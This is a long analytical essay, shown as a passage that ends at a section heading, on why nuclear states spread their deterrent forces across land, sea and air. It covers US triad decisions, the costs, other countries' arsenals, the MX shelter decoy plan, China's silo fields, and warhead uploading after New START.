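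McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, had to decide how much of this to pay for. His July 1968 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson* concluded that the existing programme gave the country "timely and efficient options" for meeting the greater-than-expected threat until 1977. The Joint Chiefs wanted $86.8 billion for strategic forces over five years, but Clifford recommended $49.3 billion. He turned down a new ICBM that would have cost $9.1 billion over ten years, a new bomber at $8.5 billion, and two kinds of missile ship. He continued early work on the long-range submarine system and kept open the option of a light defence for the Minuteman silos, an option that needed no extra money the following year.

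For Clifford, hedging mostly meant being able to respond in time. This is much cheaper than buying a complete extra force, but it works only if the United States sees the threat coming, as it might with new missiles that need flight tests. It offers little protection against a secret advance in finding submarines.

### Which surprises does the hedge cover?

Since the Cold War, American officials have used "hedge" for several different dangers, and it is easy to read too much into the word. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2010, the Obama administration's statement of nuclear policy, recommended keeping all three legs partly as a hedge against technical problems or vulnerabilities. Under the same policy, the United States kept warheads in storage in case a weapon failed or relations with other powers became much worse. Either could happen without an opponent discovering anything.

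The 2018 review under Donald Trump was more specific, separating geopolitical, technological, operational and programmatic risks. Programmatic risks include delays in replacing old weapons. The review identified no near-term threat to American missile submarines but still called for a hedge against advances in anti-submarine warfare. It also repeated the Scowcroft Commission's argument that three legs divide an opponent's effort. The Biden administration's 2022 review removed hedging against an uncertain future from the formal roles of nuclear weapons but kept the triad.

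The distinction matters because different dangers require different backups. If a fault grounds one type of warhead, a second design in storage may solve the problem, even if both go on the same submarine. If Russia or China builds a much larger arsenal, extra warheads on existing missiles may help. Neither measure protects submarines that an opponent has learned to find. Of these dangers, such a discovery is the strongest reason for a separate leg, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Wellerstein reports that at a State Department discussion in 2016, defenders of ICBMs argued that an adversary might one day be able to target submarines. He was not persuaded, because the argument relied on a hypothetical future technology.

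The only serious official attempt to drop legs of the triad came before any of these reviews. According to Friedman and colleagues, Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, led working groups in the first Nuclear Posture Review under Bill Clinton. Carter suggested a force of as few as ten Trident submarines carrying a total of up to 1,440 warheads. He worried more about accidental launches and miscalculation than about a deliberate attack. The services and their allies in Congress objected, several senators wrote to Clinton in support of all three legs, and the proposal failed. Many of the lawmakers involved had jobs in their districts that depended on the triad.

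### What does a third leg cost?

In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. The total covers operating the current forces, replacing most of them, and running the warhead laboratories and the command system. If the United States dropped one leg of the triad, it would still have to pay for much of this.

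Friedman and colleagues estimated in 2013 that giving up bombers and ICBMs and relying only on submarines would eventually save about $20 billion a year. That is roughly a fifth of the 2025 projection, though the comparison is loose because prices and programmes have changed since. They thought keeping the ICBMs would be easier politically but would save less.

The Air Force also uses bombers in conventional wars, which further complicates Watson's proposal to drop the nuclear bombers. If it kept the aircraft and gave up only their nuclear role, it would save the cost of nuclear weapons, training and security but not the cost of the fleet. The bomber was already the expensive leg in 1961, when McNamara calculated that a wing of 45 B-52s, with its tankers and missiles, cost as much over five years as 250 Minuteman missiles in silos or six Polaris submarines.

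### Can a late argument still be sound?

The argument for keeping the triad as a hedge can be correct regardless of why the weapons were first built. If an opponent learned to find submarines tomorrow, a working ICBM would be just as useful whether the Air Force originally wanted it for insurance or for its budget. Critics who show that the triad was an accident still need to show that the country would be safe without it.

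The history does weaken the case in other ways. Nobody designed the three legs to fail independently, so their independence needs checking. The services also had a strong interest in keeping what they had, so there is good reason to ask for evidence when one service describes a new threat to another's leg.

The insurance argument supports having forces that survive by different means, but not necessarily the three the United States has. Someone planning for a breakthrough in submarine detection would probably not choose today's silos and parked bombers. When McNamara considered that danger in 1961, he asked for mobile ICBMs. In 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States recommended looking into them again for part of the future ICBM force.

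## How have other nuclear states spread the risk?

Eight countries besides the United States have nuclear weapons. Russia, China and India can each launch them from land, sea and air. France has them on submarines and aircraft, and Britain only on submarines. Pakistan relies on land-based missiles and aircraft, and North Korea on land-based missiles alone. Israel may have nuclear missiles at sea, but it has never admitted to having any nuclear weapons.

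The table shows roughly how many warheads each country had for each leg in January 2026. The estimates come from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), which summarises the Nuclear Notebook surveys they publish with colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

| State | Land-based missiles | Sea-based missiles | Aircraft | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,092 | 928 | 586 | 1,794 | 4,400 |
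| China | 509 | 72 | 20 | 19 | 620 |
| France | 0 | 240 | 50 | 0 | 290 |
| Britain | 0 | 120 | 0 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 104 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 126 | 0 | 36 | 8 | 170 |
| Israel | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Russia's "other" warheads are for shorter-range weapons, including naval and air-defence missiles. Britain's are retired warheads that it will probably bring back into service, and those of China, India and Pakistan are probably for missiles that are not ready yet. The North Korean total is especially uncertain. South Korea's defence minister has put it at 80 to 120, according to a Reuters report carried by the Carnegie Endowment. The figures are also a poor guide to readiness, because China, India, Pakistan and Israel probably keep most or all of their warheads in storage.

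Kristensen and Korda think the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason nuclear states modernise their arsenals. They also cite ageing equipment, lobbying and the lack of arms control treaties. But a government that wants a secure second strike can still decide that one leg is enough.

### Britain's single leg

Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998 and has relied on missile submarines ever since. It has four, one of which is usually in overhaul, and it keeps at least one on patrol at all times. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads. An opponent that learned to find that submarine could destroy it and the ones in port on the same day, and Britain has no other nuclear force of its own.

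Successive governments accepted this risk because they thought a detection breakthrough unlikely. The 2006 white paper on replacing the submarines also considered aircraft, silos and surface ships. It judged that a radical technical advance was unlikely to take away the submarine's main advantages, and that a submarine would still be by far the least vulnerable choice. In 2013 the government's Trident Alternatives Review concluded that submarines on continuous patrol gave Britain the highest assurance available from a single system. It also found that a warhead for a new cruise missile would take about 24 years to develop, so Britain would still have to build some Trident submarines to fill the gap.

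These are good reasons to choose submarines if Britain can have only one system, but they do not show that a second system would be useless. A backup only has to survive whatever makes the submarines vulnerable, and a truck-mounted missile might do that even if it were easier to destroy in most other circumstances.

Cost is a better argument against a second leg, since Britain is struggling to maintain the one it has. Patrols lasted about 60 to 70 days in the 1970s but have reached 150 to 200 days in recent years because refits of the old submarines have run late. The first replacement was due in 2028 but will not enter service until the early 2030s. Britain has not successfully test-launched a Trident missile for more than a decade, although test equipment attached to the missile caused the 2024 failure. Funding a second leg from the submarine budget might protect Britain against a detection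 breakthrough but raise the risk of an ordinary failure at sea, which is much more likely.

In June 2025 the UK government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, under which allied aircraft can carry American B61-12 bombs. The aircraft will be based at RAF Marham in Norfolk and should take up the role in the early 2030s.

The aircraft do not give Britain a second leg that it could use to retaliate on its own. The bombs stay in American custody, so if Britain lost its submarines, it could retaliate with nuclear weapons only if the American president agreed to release them. The aircraft will also share one well-known base, and they would have to get through air defences to reach a target in Russia. They do give NATO more aircraft for its nuclear mission and Britain a larger part in it.

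Britain's main hedge is therefore its allies. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France said they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. An opponent that found the British submarine would still face the risk of French and American retaliation. This helps most if the problem is specific to Britain, such as a badly repaired submarine. A new sensor that could find British submarines might also find French ones, and France would then have to rely on its aircraft.

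### Why France kept its aircraft

France had a triad until 1996, when President Jacques Chirac decided to close the 18 missile silos on the Plateau d'Albion. The missiles were ageing, and Chirac judged that submarines and aircraft would be enough after the Cold War. French governments have since argued that the two remaining legs complement each other. Submarines are meant to guarantee a second strike, while aircraft are more visible and flexible. Aircraft suit the single limited nuclear strike that French doctrine allows as a final warning.

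The silos would have been a poor hedge in any case. Russia could have attacked all 18 with 36 warheads, two per silo. The American silos are protected partly by their number, but a small country would have to build many silos to get much of that benefit. Aircraft are just as easy to find at their bases, but they can disperse to other airfields if there is time in a crisis.

France assigns about 50 of its 290 warheads to aircraft. Ten of these are for aircraft on its only aircraft carrier, and Kristensen and Korda believe the navy normally keeps them in storage. If an opponent destroyed every French submarine, France could retaliate with at most 50 warheads, and only if the aircraft got off the ground. That would still be a serious threat to any country's cities. Britain would have no warheads left to use after a similar loss, because it deploys them only on submarines.

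France is now expanding the air leg of its nuclear force. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced that the Luxeuil air base in eastern France would regain its nuclear role, with two squadrons of Rafale aircraft by 2035. This will probably double the number of French aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. A faster, longer-range missile is due in the mid-2030s. In March 2026 Macron said France would also increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the total.

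These decisions came as Macron was offering to discuss how French nuclear weapons might protect the rest of Europe, and visible aircraft help reassure allies. Worry about submarine detection was probably not the main motive, but the larger air force will still improve the hedge against it.

### Russia's four kinds of long-range force

Russia and China divide their ICBMs between silos and mobile launchers, which survive in different ways, so in practice each country has four kinds of long-range force. The next table draws on two Notebook tables by Kristensen and colleagues, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*. It leaves out shorter-range weapons, including about 100 Chinese warheads for the DF-26 missile.

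| Force | Russian launchers | Russian warheads | Chinese launchers | Chinese warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | 126 | 534 | 343 | 221 |
| Mobile ICBMs | 198 | 558 | 132 | 188 |
| Submarine missiles | 208 | 928 | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 60 | 586 | 20 | 20 |

Russia has the most even spread of any nuclear state. Submarines carry about 39 per cent of its deployed long-range warheads, compared with 58 per cent in the United States. Russia has reason to be cautious about relying on submarines, because the American navy tracked some Soviet ones during the Cold War. If an opponent found every Russian submarine today, Russia would still have about 1,090 deployed warheads in its other forces, about half of them on mobile launchers that the opponent would also have to find.

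Having several forces also helps Russia cope with late and faulty weapons. Its largest silo-based missile, the Voevoda, dates from 1988. The replacement, Sarmat, is more than eight years late, and a failed test in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. *Nuclear Tracker* (2026), from the Indian research centre CAPSS, reports that Sarmat had only its second successful test in May 2026. Meanwhile, the newer Yars missile, deployed on trucks and in silos, carries more than half of Russia's ICBM warheads.

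Bombers have proved the easiest part of Russia's nuclear force to attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed about seven Tu-95 bombers at their bases, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and did not need a detection breakthrough to find the bombers. Russia dispersed many of its bombers to other bases that year. The attack did not hit Russia's ICBMs or missile submarines, so it did little damage to the country's ability to retaliate.

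### What would Poseidon and Burevestnik add?

Russia is also developing two unusual nuclear weapons. Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo that a submarine would launch towards a distant coast. Burevestnik is a ground-launched, nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly much farther than an ordinary one. In a March 2018 speech, Vladimir Putin presented both as answers to American missile defences, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had limited until the United States left it in 2002. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian leaders have long believed these defences could one day undermine Russia's ability to retaliate.

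Silos, trucks and submarines protect Russia's missiles in different ways before launch, but the missiles then all fly through space, where a good enough defence could stop them. Three of Russia's four forces could therefore fail for the same reason. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these three carry 1,596 of Russia's 1,796 deployed long-range warheads, or 89 per cent. A torpedo or a low-flying cruise missile would not have to pass the same interceptors.

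But Russia already has other ways around a missile defence. Its bombers carry cruise missiles, and 12 of its ICBMs carry Avangard, a glider that can manoeuvre on the way to its target. In 2025 the United States also had only 44 interceptors designed to stop ICBMs, far too few to stop an attack by hundreds of warheads. The case for the new weapons depends on a much larger American defence, such as one that could stop most of the warheads left after an American first strike.

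The new weapons would do less to help Russia survive that first strike. Poseidon would have to wait on a submarine, so a breakthrough in submarine detection could threaten it along with the rest of the fleet. Burevestnik does not depend on submarines, but it is slow. Russia claims the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, roughly the speed of an airliner. A late arrival does not matter much for retaliation, but the long flight would give fighters and air defences many hours to look for the missile.

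Neither weapon is ready. Burevestnik suffered several catastrophic test failures before the 2025 flight, and Kristensen and colleagues list it for deployment in 2028. Russia says it also tested Poseidon in October 2025. A few days later, after a decade of construction, it launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon. The submarine may enter service in late 2026. Some analysts think both weapons are mainly for prestige or bargaining. The small number of launchers so far fits that view, but it would also fit a modest hedge that Russia could expand later.

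### How China built up three legs

China put its first ICBMs in silos in the early 1980s and for a long time had only 18 such silos. In 2006 it introduced the DF-31, a solid-fuel missile on a mobile launcher, and it gradually added submarines. The air force had dropped bombs in nuclear tests in the 1960s and 1970s, but its nuclear role then lapsed for years.

In March 2020 China began building three large silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also building 30 more silos in the mountains for its older DF-5 missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) describes these projects, together with new bases for mobile ICBMs, as the largest expansion of the Chinese arsenal ever.

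Outside analysts found China's missile silo fields in commercial satellite images, so China has to rely on the number of silos rather than on concealment to protect them. At two warheads per silo, attacking 350 silos would take 700 warheads, or about half of those on American ballistic missiles. The silos are about three kilometres apart and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial images, though they note that China could have done it unseen. Empty silos may still be useful if an attacker cannot tell which ones are empty.

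The Pentagon believes that China is also moving towards launch on warning, and that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. If the system is reliable, it will make the silos a better backup for the mobile launchers and submarines.

China has not explained why it built the silos and has barely acknowledged them. Kristensen and colleagues think it probably had several reasons, including surviving a first strike, getting past missile defences, better balancing silos and mobile launchers, responding to other countries' arsenals and gaining prestige. The nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao puts more weight on politics. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his argument that Chinese leaders thought apparent weakness was inviting American pressure, and that many senior officials do not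 know the government's nuclear strategy.

These explanations overlap, because a force that an opponent could destroy would not make China look strong for long. China's choice of weapons does suggest some hedging. If China had wanted only more warheads, putting several on each new silo missile would have been cheaper than digging hundreds of silos. Kristensen and colleagues count just one warhead on each.

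At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed new weapons for all three legs of its nuclear force, including equipment for its silo missiles, a mobile ICBM called the DF-61, the JL-3 submarine missile and the JL-1, a ballistic missile launched from a bomber. The parade was partly a display of national power. It may also have had a practical purpose, since a hedge deters an attack only if the attacker knows it exists.

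But the three legs are less equal than they looked in the parade. Land-based missiles account for about 85 per cent of the warheads that Kristensen and colleagues assign to Chinese forces. The air leg consists of about 20 H-6N bombers, which cannot reach the continental United States and return. The sea leg is more useful. China keeps its six missile submarines on nearly continuous patrol, and on 6 July 2026 one of them fired what was probably an older JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific.

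How well this would work in a surprise attack depends on where the warheads are. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only about 34 of China's 620 warheads are on missiles in peacetime. China keeps most of the rest in regional stores and a central store in the Qinling mountains, so forces that would survive in different ways may depend on the same storage system. The researchers consider a nuclear attack without a crisis first unlikely. They also argue that no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles it keeps in tunnels across large mountain areas. That seems right for current sensors, but a secret detection breakthrough could weaken both arguments, because it would make a surprise attack more tempting and the launchers easier to find.

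### The four smaller arsenals

India came closer than the United States to planning a triad in advance. In 1999 a government advisory board published a draft nuclear doctrine that called for aircraft, mobile land-based missiles and forces at sea. India did not yet have a missile submarine, although it had been working on a nuclear-powered one for many years. The draft also said India would not use nuclear weapons first, a policy that gives a country a strong reason to care about which of its weapons would survive an attack.

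The sea leg is still the weakest of India's three. India commissioned its third missile submarine, INS *Aridhaman*, in April 2026, and Kristensen and Korda expect a fourth in 2027. They think only one boat may sometimes carry nuclear weapons, with about 12 warheads on missiles with a range of 700 kilometres. Those missiles could not reach China's main cities from the Indian Ocean. A missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres should be ready in about 2027. Until then, India's hedge against China consists mostly of land-based missiles. CAPSS reports that in May 2026 India tested a version of the longest-range one, Agni-V, with several warheads.

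Pakistan's plans follow India's more directly. In 2017 it tested Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of 450 kilometres, which its military presented as a response to nuclear developments in the region. The missile is not yet in service. The fighting of May 2025 gave Pakistan another reason to want weapons at sea. India used conventional weapons to hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments tried to keep the conflict from becoming nuclear, but the strikes showed that India could reach those bases.

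Some countries have also tried launching missiles from trains. North Korea fired short-range missiles from one in 2021, and India tested its Agni-P missile from a rail launcher in September 2025. The Pentagon believes China is considering rail launchers for the DF-41. A train can carry a heavy missile a long way and blend in with ordinary traffic, but it has to stay on the tracks. Trains, like trucks, survive by moving and hiding, so they would add less protection than silos or submarines against a new way of tracking vehicles.

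Israel has not said why it spreads its warheads across land, air and sea, so outsiders can only infer its reasons from the weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has 50 warheads for ballistic missiles, 30 for aircraft and 10 for cruise missiles on five diesel-electric submarines. Because Israel is so small, an attacker would not have to search a large area to threaten its land and air forces. Even a few warheads at sea would make a successful first strike much harder, so hedging is a likely motive.

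North Korea has many types of land-based missile but no nuclear force in service at sea. In February 2026, Kim Jong Un promised to arm surface ships and underwater forces with nuclear weapons, according to APLN's *Quarterly Nuclear Memo* (2026). Surface ships are easier to find than submarines, so arming them would add less protection, though it would give the navy a more important role.

Rivalry between armed services could explain such decisions as well as it explains parts of the American triad. Researchers know about the American rivalry largely because the United States has opened many of its records. The other nuclear states have released far fewer, if any, so the lack of similar evidence from China, Pakistan or North Korea is a poor reason to think their services compete less.

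## How do decoys and reserve forces protect retaliation?

A government that cannot afford another leg can still hedge with the kinds of weapon it already owns, by giving an attacker false targets or by holding some weapons back. The most ambitious plan for false targets came from the Carter administration, which decided in 1979 to hide 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to examine the plan and the alternatives, and the resulting report, *MX Missile Basing* (1981), explains in detail how such a scheme could work and how it could fail.

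### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

The Air Force would have divided the field into 200 clusters. Each would have had 23 shelters about a mile apart, one real missile, and 22 "mass simulators", concrete structures with the same weight, centre of gravity and magnetic properties as the missile and its launcher. A covered truck would have visited every shelter in a cluster and either left the missile there or pretended to, with crews doing the same things for the same length of time at each stop. Each shelter had to withstand an explosion at the next shelter, but not a direct hit, so one warhead could destroy at most one shelter.

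The Soviet Union would have known where all 4,600 shelters were, but not which 200 held missiles. The Air Force designed the shelters so that Soviet satellites could still check the number of missiles for arms control. The Air Force could put simulators in all the shelters of a cluster and open plugs in the roofs so that a satellite could see there was no extra missile inside.

An attacker that could not tell full shelters from empty ones needed at least 4,600 warheads to attack every missile. An attacker that could tell them apart needed about 200. The table shows roughly how many missiles would survive in each case. It uses the Office of Technology Assessment's assumption that a warhead has an 85 per cent chance of destroying its target, and it assumes that the attacker spreads any extra warheads evenly over the same targets.

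| Warheads aimed at the field | Missiles left if locations are secret | Missiles left if locations are known |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 193 | 30 |
| 400 | 185 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 89 | 0 |
| 4,600 | 30 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 17 | 0 |

The Air Force had sized the field for an attack by about 3,000 warheads. The 89 surviving missiles would have carried 890 warheads, enough for a large second strike.

The Soviet Union could also have defeated the shelter field by building more warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that, without arms control, the Soviets could aim 6,000 to 7,000 warheads at the MX by 1990 and 11,000 to 12,000 by 1995. To keep 100 missiles safe, the United States would have needed more missiles, as well as 8,250 shelters by 1990 and 12,500 by 1995. The estimated cost would have risen from $43.5 billion to $62.4 billion and then $82.6 billion, in 1980 dollars. The General Accounting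 Office (GAO) also warned in 1981 that without a treaty limiting Soviet warheads, the field might have to grow or be protected by missile defences.

The United States would probably have noticed thousands of new Soviet warheads, but perhaps too late. Shelters took so long to build that the government would have had to decide how many it needed before it had firm evidence of what the Soviet Union was building.

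### One clue could defeat every decoy

The Air Force called its task "preservation of location uncertainty". Engineers had to deal with dozens of possible differences between missiles and simulators, such as heat, magnetism and the way a loaded truck moved. They also had to ensure that the crews' routines and conversations did not reveal where the missiles were. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this equivalent to a new technology. It warned that a single difference the Air Force failed to hide could endanger the whole missile force if the Soviet Union could observe it.

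The 4,400 decoys would have forced the Soviet Union to use many more warheads, but they would all have had the same basic design, so a method that exposed one might well have exposed the rest. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a break in the secrecy would probably be a "silent event", so the Air Force might have gone on relying on decoys that no longer protected its missiles.

The analysts also gave some reasons for confidence. A leak might reveal only a few missiles, or only narrow down their possible locations. For example, if the Soviet Union learned which half of each cluster held the missile, it would still need about 2,300 warheads. The Air Force could vary the simulators at random, making it harder to find a difference that distinguished them from missiles everywhere. Its own inspectors, who had full access, would probably notice a weakness before an outsider did.

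An attacker would also have to trust its method without being able to look inside the shelters. If it identified the right shelter in nine clusters out of ten and fired two warheads at each shelter it picked, about 24 missiles would survive, carrying 240 warheads. A Soviet leader would therefore have needed a nearly perfect method and good reason to believe it was that accurate.

Even with missile defence, the MX would still have depended on secrecy. The Army was developing a short-range interceptor system called LoADS that could probably shoot down the first warhead aimed at each MX. If the locations were secret, the attacker would have to send two warheads to every shelter, a total of 9,200. If it knew the locations, it would need only 400, still 23 times fewer. The interceptors would also have had to be hidden in the shelters, giving the Soviet Union something else to look for.

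The MX shelters and missile submarines would both have relied on concealment, but finding a submarine means picking out a faint signal from ocean noise, while finding an MX would have meant telling a real missile from a decoy, often at close range. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that solving one problem would not help much with the other, so the shelters could have been a useful hedge against a breakthrough in submarine detection.

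They listed the shelters among five feasible ways to base the MX, but said nobody could know whether the concealment would work until the Air Force had tested full-scale equipment, which it planned to do in 1982 and 1983. Ronald Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981, so nobody found out whether it would. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a later history from the American defence information centre DSIAC, reports that the evaluation of the shelters found "no negative features". That may be true of their ability to withstand an explosion, but not of the concealment.

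### Are China's silo fields a shell game?

In a shell game, a player hides a pea under one of several shells and shuffles them while others guess where it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* used the term for the MX plan in 1981, and several analysts used it for China's new silo fields in 2021. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons expert at the Middlebury Institute, told the military magazine Coffee or Die that China was probably engaged in "deceptive basing" and compared the silos to the MX shelters. The 2021 news report *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* included one theory that China would move 20 or more missiles among more than 200 silos.

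The alternative was that China would fill most or all of the silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* (2021) did not choose between these readings. It calculated that filling the roughly 250 silos then under construction could raise the number of warheads on Chinese ICBMs from about 185 to 415 with one warhead per missile, or to more than 875 with three.

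The next table compares how much secrecy would protect each field. The last column shows the factor by which the number of warheads an attacker needs would fall if it knew which silos or shelters held missiles.

| Field | Silos or shelters | Missiles | Reduction in warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX plan | 4,600 | 200 | 23 times |
| China, shell-game theory of 2021 | More than 200 | 20 or more | About 10 times |
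| China, using the Pentagon's loading estimate | About 320 | More than 100 | About 3 times at most |
| American Minuteman force | 450 | 400 | 1.1 times |

The Pentagon's estimate that more than 100 silos are loaded counts against the most extreme version of the shell-game theory, because fields with that many missiles would depend much less on secrecy than the MX would have. If China fills every silo, an attacker will not need to find out which ones hold missiles. Frequently moving missiles between China's vertical silos would also be harder than it was meant to be for the MX, because the Office of Technology Assessment found that crews could move a missile faster between horizontal shelters.

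Analysts also disagree about what the silos are for. War on the Rocks reported that some saw a major change in China's nuclear posture, while others thought China was strengthening its existing ability to retaliate. Lewis took the second view, according to TWZ's *Is China Reviving America’s Cold War-Era “Shell Game” ICBM Deployment Strategy?* (2021). Empty silos would support this view because they can absorb warheads but are useless for attacking first, whereas filled silos fit either view.

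China has kept building around the silo fields. Asia Times relayed a 2026 Reuters report of more than 80 concrete launch pads near Hami, along with new command and communications sites. In the article's interpretation, mobile ICBMs could launch from the pads. If that is right, an attacker might have to target the pads as well as the silos, or find out which pads were in use.

### Weapons held back during a war

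Holding some weapons back from the first retaliation gives the opponent a reason not to attack again, because a country that has used all its weapons has nothing left to threaten with. A reserve also gives the country another chance if the first missiles fail for an unforeseen reason, such as a missile defence that works better than expected. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the Soviet Union to keep a reserve too, and allowed for this when it estimated how many warheads could attack the MX.

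Few weapons can be held in reserve for long. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that MX missiles carried on aircraft might have to be used within five or six hours if the Soviet Union destroyed the airfields where the planes could refuel. Silo missiles that relied on launching before the attack arrived could not wait at all. Small submarines could stay ready for several months, and missiles in shelters could also last a long time if they survived the attack.

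But holding missiles in reserve gives the opponent more time to look for the submarines that carry them. A search method that took a week to find each submarine would be too slow to prevent immediate retaliation, but it could let the opponent destroy much of a reserve over the following months. The reserve also needs command and communications systems that still work weeks into a nuclear war.

### Why keep two kinds of warhead?

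The other kind of reserve is warheads in storage. The United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile in 2026, with about 1,700 deployed and 1,930 in reserve, according to The Washington Times (2026). The reserve warheads can replace a type that develops a fault or add to the deployed force.

The United States keeps two types of warhead for each kind of ballistic missile to limit the damage if one type has a fault. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Preserves Multiple-Warhead Flexibility for Sentinel ICBM* notes that Minuteman carries either the W87 or the W78. The Trident submarine missile carries the W76 or the W88. If each type of ICBM warhead were on 200 of the 400 missiles and one type failed, the other 200 missiles would still work. Crews could then replace the faulty warheads with stored ones of the other type, if there were enough. In the 1960s, the United States found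 such a fault in the W47, an early submarine warhead.

Storage matters more because the United States cannot make new warheads quickly. In 2015 Congress set a 2030 production target of 80 plutonium components, which officials later judged impossible to meet, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție* (2026), a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article.

A second warhead type protects only against faults in the warhead. Both ICBM warheads use the same missile, and both submarine warheads use Trident, so a serious fault in Trident would prevent the use of both the W76 and the W88.

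### What happened after New START expired?

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, which removed the legal barrier to "uploading", or putting stored warheads onto deployed missiles and bombers. Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

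The Federation of American Scientists worked out what the United States could do with each part of its force.

| Change | Warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Load weapons onto bombers | Up to 800 in total | Days or weeks for those already at the bases |
| Add warheads to submarine missiles | 400 to 500 extra, or 800 to 900 at most | Many months |
| Add warheads to about half the ICBMs | About 400 extra | Longer than for the submarines |

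Submarine missiles carry an average of four or five warheads each and can carry eight. Filling every missile would leave fewer options for a small strike, so the analysts thought a partial increase more realistic. Each submarine would also have to return to port. The Navy could reopen the four launch tubes it had converted on each submarine to meet the treaty limits. Congress provided $62 million for this in 2025, but the work could take months or years.

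The United States did not immediately do any of this. Donald Trump declined Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry* (2026) quotes Admiral Rich Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, as saying after the treaty expired that "nothing's changed", and reports him saying that the president would decide whether to put several warheads on ICBMs. The Air Force had said in 2025 that it could put more warheads on its ICBMs if ordered, and it sometimes tests them with several, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. But TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* (2026) described the supply of suitable warheads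 as an open question.

In March 2026 the Trump administration announced a review of its nuclear programme, with a larger and more varied arsenal as one of the main topics, Adevărul reports. Russia could also expand its arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads to existing missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. A new treaty does not seem close. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*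 (2026).

### If the launchers have been found

Uploading makes each surviving launcher more powerful but no harder to find. If an opponent had secretly learned to find American submarines, it could also destroy any of the 450 warheads added to them.

If the United States learned of the breakthrough first, it could load stored warheads onto its ICBMs and bombers instead. Together they could carry about 1,600 warheads, close to the roughly 1,670 on all three legs in 2024, so on paper the stored warheads could make up for the loss of almost the entire submarine force.

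But the opponent would already know the locations of the silos and bombers holding those 1,600 warheads. If a surprise attack caused the losses assumed earlier, destroying every parked bomber and 95 per cent of the ICBMs before launch, only about 40 warheads would survive. Putting the bombers on alert would make far more difference than loading warheads onto the ICBMs. At the alert and escape rates from the 1983 Congressional Budget Office study, about 650 of the 800 bomber weapons would survive.

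## Has a nuclear force ever been weaker than its owner knew?

Nuclear states have relied on forces that were weaker than they believed, and historians know a fair amount about three such cases. As far as anyone outside government knows, no state has ever found a way to expose all of an opponent's submarines at once, so the three cases involve other weaknesses.

| Weakness | Who knew at first | How long it lasted | What else could retaliate | How the owner found out |
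|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas American bomber bases, early 1950s | Probably neither side in full | A few years | Bombers that could fly from home | A RAND study |
| W47 warheads on Polaris missiles, 1960s | Nobody | A few years | Bombers, ICBMs and newer Polaris missiles | Checks on warheads in service |
| Soviet missile submarines, from the late 1960s | The United States | About a decade or more | ICBMs | Partly through an American spy ring |

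Officials have also overrated the danger, fearing many weaknesses that never appeared. The best evidence comes from the General Accounting Office, which examined several of these fears in the early 1990s.

### The overseas bomber bases

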